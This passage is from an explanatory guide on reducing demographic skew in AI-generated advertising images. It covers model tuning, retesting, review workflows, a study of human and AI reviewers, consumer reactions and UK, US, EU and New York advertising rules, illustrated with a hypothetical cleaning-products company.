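Newer versions aren't reliably better either. The Unstereotype Alliance's playbook shows two grids of nurses' headshots from the same prompt, one by Nano Banana Pro (2025) and one by Nano Banana 2 (2026). The playbook attributes the better second grid to an update that "was trained on a more inclusive data set".

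Google's documents don't support that explanation. For training data, the Nano Banana 2 documentation refers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), which refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers Nano Banana Pro, refers to that same card. Both image models therefore have the same published data description, and both have a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Neither card reports a test of who appears in the images.

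The claim could still be true, because a card that points to a parent model may leave out images Google added later, but there are other possible explanations. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash image* page for developers lists new features, including the use of image search results, and doesn't mention training data. The two models also belong to different product lines, and one grid from each is too little to rule out chance. Asking for a grid may prompt the model to vary the people within it, so a grid can't show what 20 separate requests would produce.

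You can't learn anything about a model's data from its version number, so the playbook's advice to check it for this is mistaken. Nano Banana 2 may well be an improvement, though, because it had the smallest skew of seven generators in the tests on emergency scenes.

### Tuning a model

A company with an open model can train it further on a balanced set of the company's own pictures, or tune it with a reward model that gives higher scores to pictures of the people the company wants to see more of. In the video experiment, tuning with a reward model that scored women higher reduced the share of men, but men were still the majority.

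Changing how the model processes a prompt takes less computing than retraining it. *Embedding Arithmetic* shifts the numbers that represent the prompt toward a chosen group. In tests on FLUX, with 100 images per profession, this made pictures of carpenters and judges much more varied in gender, and one version also increased racial variety. The rival methods tested also improved gender variety.

Tuning a model requires technical staff and access to the model's internals, and tuning for one attribute can affect others. Preference tuning has made faces younger and more attractive, so a company that tunes for gender balance should also remeasure age and attractiveness. For most marketing teams, stating attributes in prompts according to a plan is much cheaper and easier to check.

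### Photographing real people

Photographs avoid the generator's defaults. The people in them have real ages and real kitchens, and can object if a scene looks wrong. But casting has its own defaults, and retouching can remove the ordinary looks the company paid for. A shoot also costs more per picture and usually includes fewer people, so it needs an allocation plan as much as a generated set does.

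Dove has pledged not to use AI-generated people in its advertising. A marketing researcher argued in The Conversation that this fits poorly with Dove's guide to generating inclusive pictures, and that the brand is trying to influence AI imagery instead of rejecting it. The pledge and the guide are compatible if Dove expects other people to use image generators anyway, but the pledge isn't evidence that the guide works.

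Using real people may matter most when a campaign emphasizes inclusion. The Alliance's playbook warns that a brand's reputation suffers when people see AI-made diversity as a cheap substitute for real diversity. It cites research in which people felt less threatened and had a stronger sense of belonging when they believed a brand sincerely cared.

### The political objection to built-in diversity

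Some critics object to developers building diversity into a generator at all. They argue that adjusting the people in a picture imposes a political view on a user who didn't ask for it, and sacrifices accuracy. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025, makes this argument. It objects to "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers.

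The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It doesn't apply to a private company's campaign, and it states that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to apply the documentation rules to image tools only "where practicable".

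The policy was still in force in October 2026, when the Pentagon issued contract templates for it (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). However, the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing had removed most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" from its standard AI clause. The clause still lets the government test language models for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes a procurement scholar who thinks the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

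The main reply to the objection is that a generator left alone isn't neutral. A product whose people are 96% white and 94% women doesn't match any country's population, so someone who values accuracy has reason to object to it too. Its developer's choices about data and tuning also helped produce that mix.

The objection is strongest when a product overrides what the user asked for, contradicts history or hides what it changed. Google conceded the first two after the Gemini episode. The objection is weaker when the prompt doesn't specify who to show, because the generator has to draw someone. The order allows judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Tidewell's plan would meet that standard because the company chose the people and wrote them into the prompts, so people who disagree with the target can still see what it is.

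### The retest

After applying a remedy, the tester reruns the same test set with the same number of pictures per prompt. If the remedy adds details to the prompts, the tester should add them to the original briefs and change nothing else. The tester should also rerun the neutral prompts, such as "a person", unaltered. If their results have changed too, the supplier may have updated the model, and the remedy may not explain all of the change in the other results.

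A team needs to test its revised wording on new pictures, because if it adjusted the wording until one batch looked right, that batch can't prove that the wording works. Retesting only the worst prompts is also misleading, because some will improve by chance, as many of Qwen-Image's stereotyped scenes did when researchers simply generated them again.

If the remedy is automatic, the test set also needs prompts that the remedy should not change, such as "a Viking crew" and "a 35-year-old white woman cooking". Testing these prompts would have revealed the Gemini problem before launch.

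The coders shouldn't know which pictures were made before the remedy and which after. They score presence and portrayal with the same coding sheet, and can add fields for problems that the remedy might create. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) offers two useful labels for clothes in pictures of sport. "Traditional" means that players or spectators wear traditional dress, and "impractical" means that the players' clothes are unsuitable for the activity. A picture can have both labels or only one. For example, a suit on a football pitch is impractical but not traditional.

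Suppose Tidewell runs its 40-picture plan five times and compares the result with its first test:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People 60 or over | 28 of 200 (14%) | 58 of 200 (29%) |
| Older people in a dated room | 16 of 28 (57%) | 5 of 58 (9%) |
| Older people receiving help | 3 of 28 (11%) | 20 of 58 (34%) |
| Younger people receiving help | 2 of 172 (1%) | 2 of 142 (1%) |

The first row passes, but this mainly shows that the generator followed the ages stated in the prompts. Stating "a modern kitchen" fixed the dated rooms. But when the prompt asked for an older person doing something active, the generator often added a younger person to help, a problem that a count of older customers would have missed. Tidewell could add "alone" to the prompts for every age group where the scene allows it, then generate another 200 pictures and score them again.

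## Reviewing material before publication

Problems can still arise after a set of pictures passes its tests. Someone picks a dozen for the posters, a designer crops them, and a tool adds headlines that nobody has reviewed alongside the pictures. Trade bodies have published several procedures for this stage, but these mostly list what to check and leave each company to decide who can stop an advertisement and on what grounds.

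### The published procedures

The Unstereotype Alliance released its playbook in June 2026 and built it around three skills. "Curate" means choosing the tool and the reference material, "craft" means writing prompts that specify who should appear, and "control" means that people decide what to use. Most of its advice on review comes under "control". It advises teams to decide in advance when people will check the output, use the same criteria every time, agree on how to correct faults, and use what they learn to improve their prompts. It also advises reviewers to look at outputs singly, in batches and side by side. This is the most useful advice in the playbook, because a default is visible only across a set of outputs.

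The playbook also has a grid for judging how much a use of AI could harm a brand's reputation. It combines how far the AI represents people's identity with how visible the result is outside the company. These are some of its examples:

| | Low outside visibility | High outside visibility |
|---|---|---|
| **High identity representation** | Building audience profiles from synthetic data | Developing human characters for content |
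| **Low identity representation** | Drafting a first campaign brief | Developing fantasy creatures |

The risk is highest where both are high, so an invented customer in an advertisement belongs in the highest-risk category. The rating for a first brief looks too low, because an invented detail such as Sarah's age can enter a campaign at that stage.

The Alliance states that the playbook is not guidance for "generating images or content directly", which it says carries risks that need separate consideration. A team can use the review steps for pictures of invented people, but the Alliance doesn't claim that the steps are enough.

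It also cites a finding that 44% of 133 AI systems showed gender bias. That figure dates from 2021, before any of the image generators discussed here existed. The 133 systems came from a collection already known to be biased, so the figure does not estimate how common gender bias is in AI systems generally. According to the Unstereotype Alliance (2026), the core framework is free to everyone, but only members can get the case studies and implementation guidance.

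*New framework seeks to help brands leverage AI inclusively* (2025), from the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), deals more with how a company organises itself. It lists five Ps: principles, policies, processes, people and partners. "Processes" means building safeguards into the workflow, and "partners" means making sure agencies and suppliers follow the same practices. In WFA's research, 90% of multinationals called the risk of bias extremely or very important, but only 27% said they were doing anything to reduce it. WFA wrote the framework with The Brandtech Group, which sells the Bias Breaker tool and so benefits if more companies act. An earlier WFA guide, *Guide to Potential Areas for Bias in the Creative Process*, identifies 12 places where bias can enter, but only members can download it.

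The Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026), a voluntary British guide, is clearer about who approves what. High-risk material needs approval from a senior executive and several stages of review. Limited-risk material needs approval from a manager and an expert reviewer. Minimal-risk material needs only automated screening and periodic audits.

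The guide puts general advertising without real people's likenesses in the minimal category, although the same picture would be in the top corner of the Alliance's grid. The ratings differ because the Association considers harm to consumers, such as from a false health claim, while the Alliance considers harm to the brand. The Association's categories can also give odd results. The guide rates content aimed at vulnerable groups, including elderly consumers, as high risk. A senior executive would therefore have to approve an ad for Tidewell's kitchen spray if it were aimed at people over 70, but software could screen the same ad if it were aimed at everyone.

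For checking defaults, the Alliance's rating is the better guide. Spot checks of single ads can't reveal a skew across a campaign.

### One workflow

None of these documents sets out a complete sequence, but their advice fits into six review points:

| Point | Who reviews | What they check | What stops the work | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brief | Campaign lead and a colleague from outside the team | Whether someone chose each detail about the customer | A detail nobody can justify | Target, reference figures, pass rules |
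| 2. Single items | Two people, separately | Errors and stereotyped portrayal | A query from either person | Both answers, before any discussion |
| 3. Whole batch | The same two, and people from the groups shown | Who appears, doing what, and where | A failed pass rule or an unplanned pattern | The completed coding sheet |
| 4. Finished ads | Someone new to the campaign | Pictures, words and placement together | A link between a group and a message that nobody chose | Messages counted by group |
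| 5. Release | A named manager | Open queries, legal rules, AI labels | Any open query | Name, date, list of approved files |
| 6. After release | Media team | Which ads people actually see, and complaints | A failed pass rule | Views by group, changes made |

The manager responsible for the launch date shouldn't be able to close a query alone. Otherwise, the rule in the fourth column will be dropped the first time a deadline is tight.

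For example, the draft brief for Tidewell's new campaign targets "busy families". A colleague in finance asks who chose families and learns that a language model did. Customer research shows that 70% of the intended customers have no children at home, so the brief becomes "people who cook at home".

At the second point, two reviewers check the 40 pictures separately. In one picture, a man's hearing aid isn't attached to his ear. One reviewer approves it, but the other, who wears hearing aids, questions it, and the team runs the same prompt again. The record includes both answers, so Tidewell can later see which faults only one reviewer catches.

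The batch passes at the third point. It includes 22 women and 12 people aged 60 or over, as planned. Now that the prompts include "alone", only one of the older people is receiving help.

The fault appears at the fourth point. A designer has given each picture one of two headlines, "Refill for less" or "For the kitchen you love". Every ad looks fine singly. The reviewer then sorts all 40 by headline and skin tone:

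| | Light skin | Medium or dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| "Refill for less" | 4 | 11 |
| "For the kitchen you love" | 20 | 5 |

The price headline appears on 17% of the ads showing light-skinned customers and 69% of the others. If the designer had paired headlines and pictures at random, the other ads would have received 11 or more of the 15 price headlines only about once in 800 campaigns. Together, the ads imply that light-skinned people love their kitchens and everyone else is short of money. Testing the pictures and the copy separately couldn't have revealed this pattern, because it exists only in how they were paired.

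Tidewell stops the release. To match the proportions of the batch, nine of the price headlines should go to light-skinned customers and six to the others, so five ads in each group change headlines. The reviewer then sorts the ads again by age and gender, in case the change has created another pattern.

The last check still matters after a manager approves the corrected files, because the advertising platform may show some ads more than others. The 12 ads with older customers make up 30% of the campaign. If they get only 9% of the views, the public will see a much younger mix of customers than Tidewell approved. The media team may be able to correct this by giving those ads their own budget.

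The workflow is harder to apply when software assembles the ads. MarTech's *Risks of AI-generated creative* warns that an automated system can repeat one bad claim across thousands of descriptions, emails and landing pages before anyone notices. Nobody will read 5,000 versions of an ad, but people can review the templates and the pairing rules, then a random sample of the results. If a sample of 300 contains no faults, up to about 1% of the versions, or 50 ads, could still be faulty.

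### Whether review works

No one seems to have published a test of a complete workflow like this one. The best evidence is on one part of it, how people judge single pictures. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, asked 103 US adults to imagine choosing pictures for a presentation about disabled people.

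The researchers chose 50 DALL·E 3 pictures. Forty had one of four problems: they invited pity, made the person look superhuman or otherwise extreme, centred on medicine or death, or showed equipment such as wheelchairs incorrectly. The other ten had none. Each participant rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to use each of ten pictures, then rated the same ten again. Before the second round, some participants read a one-page illustrated guide to the four problems. Others saw an AI model's comments under each picture, and the rest had both or neither.

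The guide made people less willing to use stereotyped pictures. Average willingness fell from 3.8 to 3.2 among people who had only the guide, and from 4.2 to 3.6 among those who had both the guide and the AI comments. Ratings of the pictures without stereotypes hardly changed, so the guide didn't just make people more suspicious of pictures in general. The AI comments had no significant effect.

A drop of 0.6 points is modest, and the guide had no statistically clear effect on how well people thought the pictures represented disabled people (p = 0.06). Participants gave their second ratings straight after reading the guide, so the study can't show whether a reviewer would remember it a month later. They also chose pictures for an imaginary presentation, with no client or deadline.

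People's opinions of the help were a poor measure of its effect. Forty of the 52 people who saw the AI comments called them helpful or very helpful, nearly as many as the 45 of 52 who said the same about the guide. Confidence was misleading too, since people who read the guide became less confident in their judgements. Mack and colleagues suggest that these readers had been more confident before they understood how complicated the subject was. So a company shouldn't evaluate its reviewer training by asking whether reviewers feel more capable.

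The study provides little evidence about reviewing batches because it deliberately excluded stereotypes that appear only across a set, such as showing nearly every disabled person in a wheelchair. Tidewell's main problem is of this kind. The reason to check batches is that a reviewer can't detect a proportion such as 69% from a single picture.

Still, a one-page guide with example pictures costs almost nothing. Participants wanted their guide to show pictures with and without each stereotype, and some wanted to know what disabled people would like to see. Tidewell could make a similar page for older customers, with one picture of a woman being helped to clean and another of her cleaning alone.

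### Reviewers who share the model's assumptions

A reviewer can notice a stereotype and approve it anyway. Many of Mack's participants wanted the person in the picture to "look" disabled, and some accepted sadness or struggle as a way to show it. One man thought a disabled person working independently at a computer was unrealistic. Even after seeing the guide and the AI comments, one participant thought a blindfold might show that a woman was blind. A reviewer with these beliefs will approve what the generator tends to draw, and adding a second reviewer who shares them won't help.

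Generated images can also make people doubt what they know. In a follow-up study with ten people, one woman remembered a blind client who put a finger inside a glass to feel when it was full. She rewrote her prompt several times, but none of the five pictures she generated showed this. "Maybe it's not a thing," she concluded. A reviewer who has looked at hundreds of generated images of kitchens could lose confidence in their own knowledge in the same way.

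Disabled participants tended to rate stereotyped pictures lower than other participants did, although the sample was too small to test the difference. This supports asking people from the groups shown to review the batch. The Unstereotype Alliance describes how Cadbury's owner consulted an LGBTQ+ charity and its own diversity network while developing a tool that put customers into old Cadbury posters. There is no measured result, but consulting them early was sensible because people who see the brief can still change the campaign, rather than only object to it the day before launch.

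Disabled people disagree with each other too. One participant with post-traumatic stress disorder kept rewriting her prompt until the picture showed the anger and stress she had experienced. The AI comments flagged the picture as inviting pity, and she disagreed. When a member of the group disagrees with the written criteria, the team should record both views and let a person decide, preferably after asking more than one member.

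Clear criteria reduce the scope for private assumptions. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images* (2025) gives a simple method. Reviewers answer yes or no to a list of questions about a picture, and the score is:

stereotype index = number of stereotypes found / number of questions

If Tidewell asks ten questions about a picture and finds two stereotypes, the index is 0.2. The index is useful for comparing batches but dangerous as a pass mark, because it weights every question equally. A picture that contrasts dirty dark skin with clean light skin might score only 0.1 but should never be published.

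### AI tools as auditors

In several places, the Unstereotype Alliance recommends asking the AI tool to check itself, for example by assessing its output against the criteria, explaining why it chose a character, or identifying gaps in its training data.

The last request is the weakest because a language model can't consult a list of its training pictures, and in many products a different model draws the picture. It will still produce a fluent answer, perhaps based on articles about bias in other systems. The same applies to its explanation of why a character is a 34-year-old woman. Such answers can suggest things to count, but they aren't evidence of what the product does.

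A model can check finished pictures for stereotypes. The CHI study tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is no longer current. For any one type of stereotype, the model agreed with the researchers about 80% of the time, but it found nothing wrong with 17 of the 40 stereotyped pictures and flagged 2 of the other 10. Participants rated the pictures themselves before seeing the model's comments. When those comments were wrong, participants still changed their ratings to match them more than half the time.

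Newer models probably miss less, although reviewers could be more likely to trust a better model too much. The safest rule is to let the tool add queries but not remove them. Suppose 40 of Tidewell's ads contain a stereotype. A reviewer would notice 24, and a tool as accurate as the one in the study would flag 23. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together would catch about 33, but only about 14 would remain if the reviewer dropped every query that the tool didn't also raise.

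The combined figure will be lower than 33 if the tool and the reviewer share assumptions and miss the same ads. As with judging copy, a model from a different developer may help a little, but it won't replace a reviewer who wears hearing aids.

### How customers react

Bhoumik (2026), in *Consumer Responses to AI- vs. Human-Created Misrepresentative Ads*, reports three studies in which people were less forgiving of misrepresentative ads when AI had created them, because they thought less effort had gone into them. The result also held for LGBTQIA+ participants judging Pride ads. A strong brand reputation softened the reaction, so a new company risks a harsher reaction to the same mistake. If perceived effort matters, showing who reviewed an ad might earn some forgiveness, but this is a guess.

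AI-generated diversity can hurt a brand even when the portrayal is good. Southern Methodist University's *AI models in body-positivity ads feels hypocritical; disclosures can help* describes three studies at the university in which more than 700 US women saw body-positivity ads for an invented fashion brand. When the ads disclosed that the plus-size models were AI-generated, the women liked the brand less and were less willing to buy from it or recommend it. The researchers attribute this to perceived hypocrisy, because the brand was celebrating real bodies without showing any.

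Giving concrete details, such as a size range from XXS to 6XL, helped. So did adding a sentence explaining that the AI was trained only on licensed photographs of real people with diverse body types. With that sentence, the brand did as well as one that used no AI. Few advertisers could honestly make the same claim, because most leading developers don't publish enough about their training data to support it, and a false or unverifiable claim would create a worse problem than the one it solved.

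Labels may also reduce clicks. *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study* (Rijo, 2026) reports a 31.5% drop in click-through, based on research cited by the IAB. This gives companies a commercial reason to omit labels, which is one argument for requiring them by law.

The sales evidence for inclusive advertising is more encouraging but less direct. The Unstereotype Alliance's *State of the Industry Report* (2026) cites research with Oxford's Saïd Business School in which brands with more inclusive advertising had 3.46% higher short-term sales and 16.26% higher longer-term sales than other brands. They were also 62% more likely to be a consumer's first choice and had 15% higher customer loyalty.

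The Alliance overstates the commercial case by calling it "conclusive". These figures compare brands, and a brand with a bigger budget or better managers may both sell more and make more inclusive ads. The research was published in 2024 and covers advertising in general, so it can't show that inclusive pictures made by AI have the same effect. The experiments on fashion ads suggest that they sometimes don't. Tidewell could reasonably take the figures as a sign that inclusive advertising is unlikely to hurt sales, but it shouldn't put 16% in a forecast.

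### Which rules apply

Some advertising rules concern how people appear, and others only whether the audience knows that AI made them:

| Rule | Stereotyping | AI disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| UK advertising codes | Yes, if likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence | Only if leaving it out could mislead |
| US Fair Housing Act | Yes, if a housing ad indicates a preference for or against a protected group | No |
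| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No | Yes, for deepfakes |
| New York's synthetic performer law | No | Yes, for AI-made performers |

**UK stereotyping rules.** Since June 2019, a UK rule has banned gender stereotypes in ads if they are likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applies it to broadcast and non-broadcast ads. The rule doesn't ban every picture of a woman cleaning. CAP, the committee that writes the non-broadcast code, says in its guidance that harmful stereotypes are "not endemic in advertising", and it restricts particular kinds of depiction.

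One ruling close to Tidewell's business, described in Simkins' *Walk the line*, concerned an ad for a cleaning tool called the Spin Scrubber. Most of the people cleaning were women, and four of them suggested that they felt pressure to keep the house tidy. The only identifiable man cleaned patio furniture and expressed no such pressure. The ASA found that the ad broke the rule. The problem was the contrast between the women and the man, which a reviewer looking at one scene at a time could have missed.

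The rule also applies when AI makes the pictures. In July 2026, the ASA upheld a complaint about an ad for SoulTalk, a chatbot app, that used AI-generated images of women. Gordons LLP's *ASA ruling on mobile app* (2026) reports that the ad sexualised and objectified women. Race comes under the general rule on offence. The cosmetics trade body CTPA describes an August 2025 ruling against a shower gel ad for its comparison between models, which used black skin for "before" and white skin for "after".

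These rules concern what an ad includes. They don't require a campaign to show older or disabled people, so Tidewell could leave them out of all 40 pictures without breaking the stereotyping rule.

**US housing ads.** The Fair Housing Act bans housing ads that indicate "any preference, limitation, or discrimination" based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. The ban can cover pictures as well as words. In a 1991 case against the *New York Times*, the plaintiffs complained that housing ads over 20 years had shown thousands of people, almost none of them Black, and that the few Black people were mostly building staff, entertainers or others who weren't potential buyers. A federal appeals court let the case proceed, using the test of what an ordinary reader would conclude from the ads. Another appeals court rejected a similar claim against a Cincinnati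 newspaper the same year, so the law on patterns across many ads is less settled than the law on a single ad that states a preference. A letting company whose generator draws only white tenants should still take legal advice before publishing.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. ISBA's *The Marketer's Framework for AI-Enabled Content Creation* (2026) gave August 2026 as the starting date and warned in February that a delay was possible. The European Commission's proposed delay concerned the machine-readable marks that developers must add, so advertisers shouldn't assume they have extra time. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic. An invented customer who resembles no real person may fall outside that definition, while a generated picture of a real hotel is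 more likely to be covered.

**Disclosure in New York.** A state law that took effect in June 2026 requires advertisers to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer", an AI-made figure who appears to be a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Tidewell's invented, photorealistic customers could therefore need a label in New York even if they don't need one in Paris.

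**Disclosure elsewhere.** Britain has no rule that expressly requires AI disclosure in ads, according to ISBA, but advertisers must consider whether omitting it would mislead people. Meta and TikTok add labels to material they identify as AI-altered, whatever the advertiser decides. In the US, the IAB issued voluntary disclosure rules on 18 August 2026 that give advertisers 60 days to name someone responsible, as Rijo reports. Broader American guidance is less advanced. MediaPost's *Will Responsible AI Be Deja Vu All Over Again* (2026) reported in October that the ANA, the 4As and the IAB, all trade bodies, had met to begin work on an "AI Responsibility" framework.
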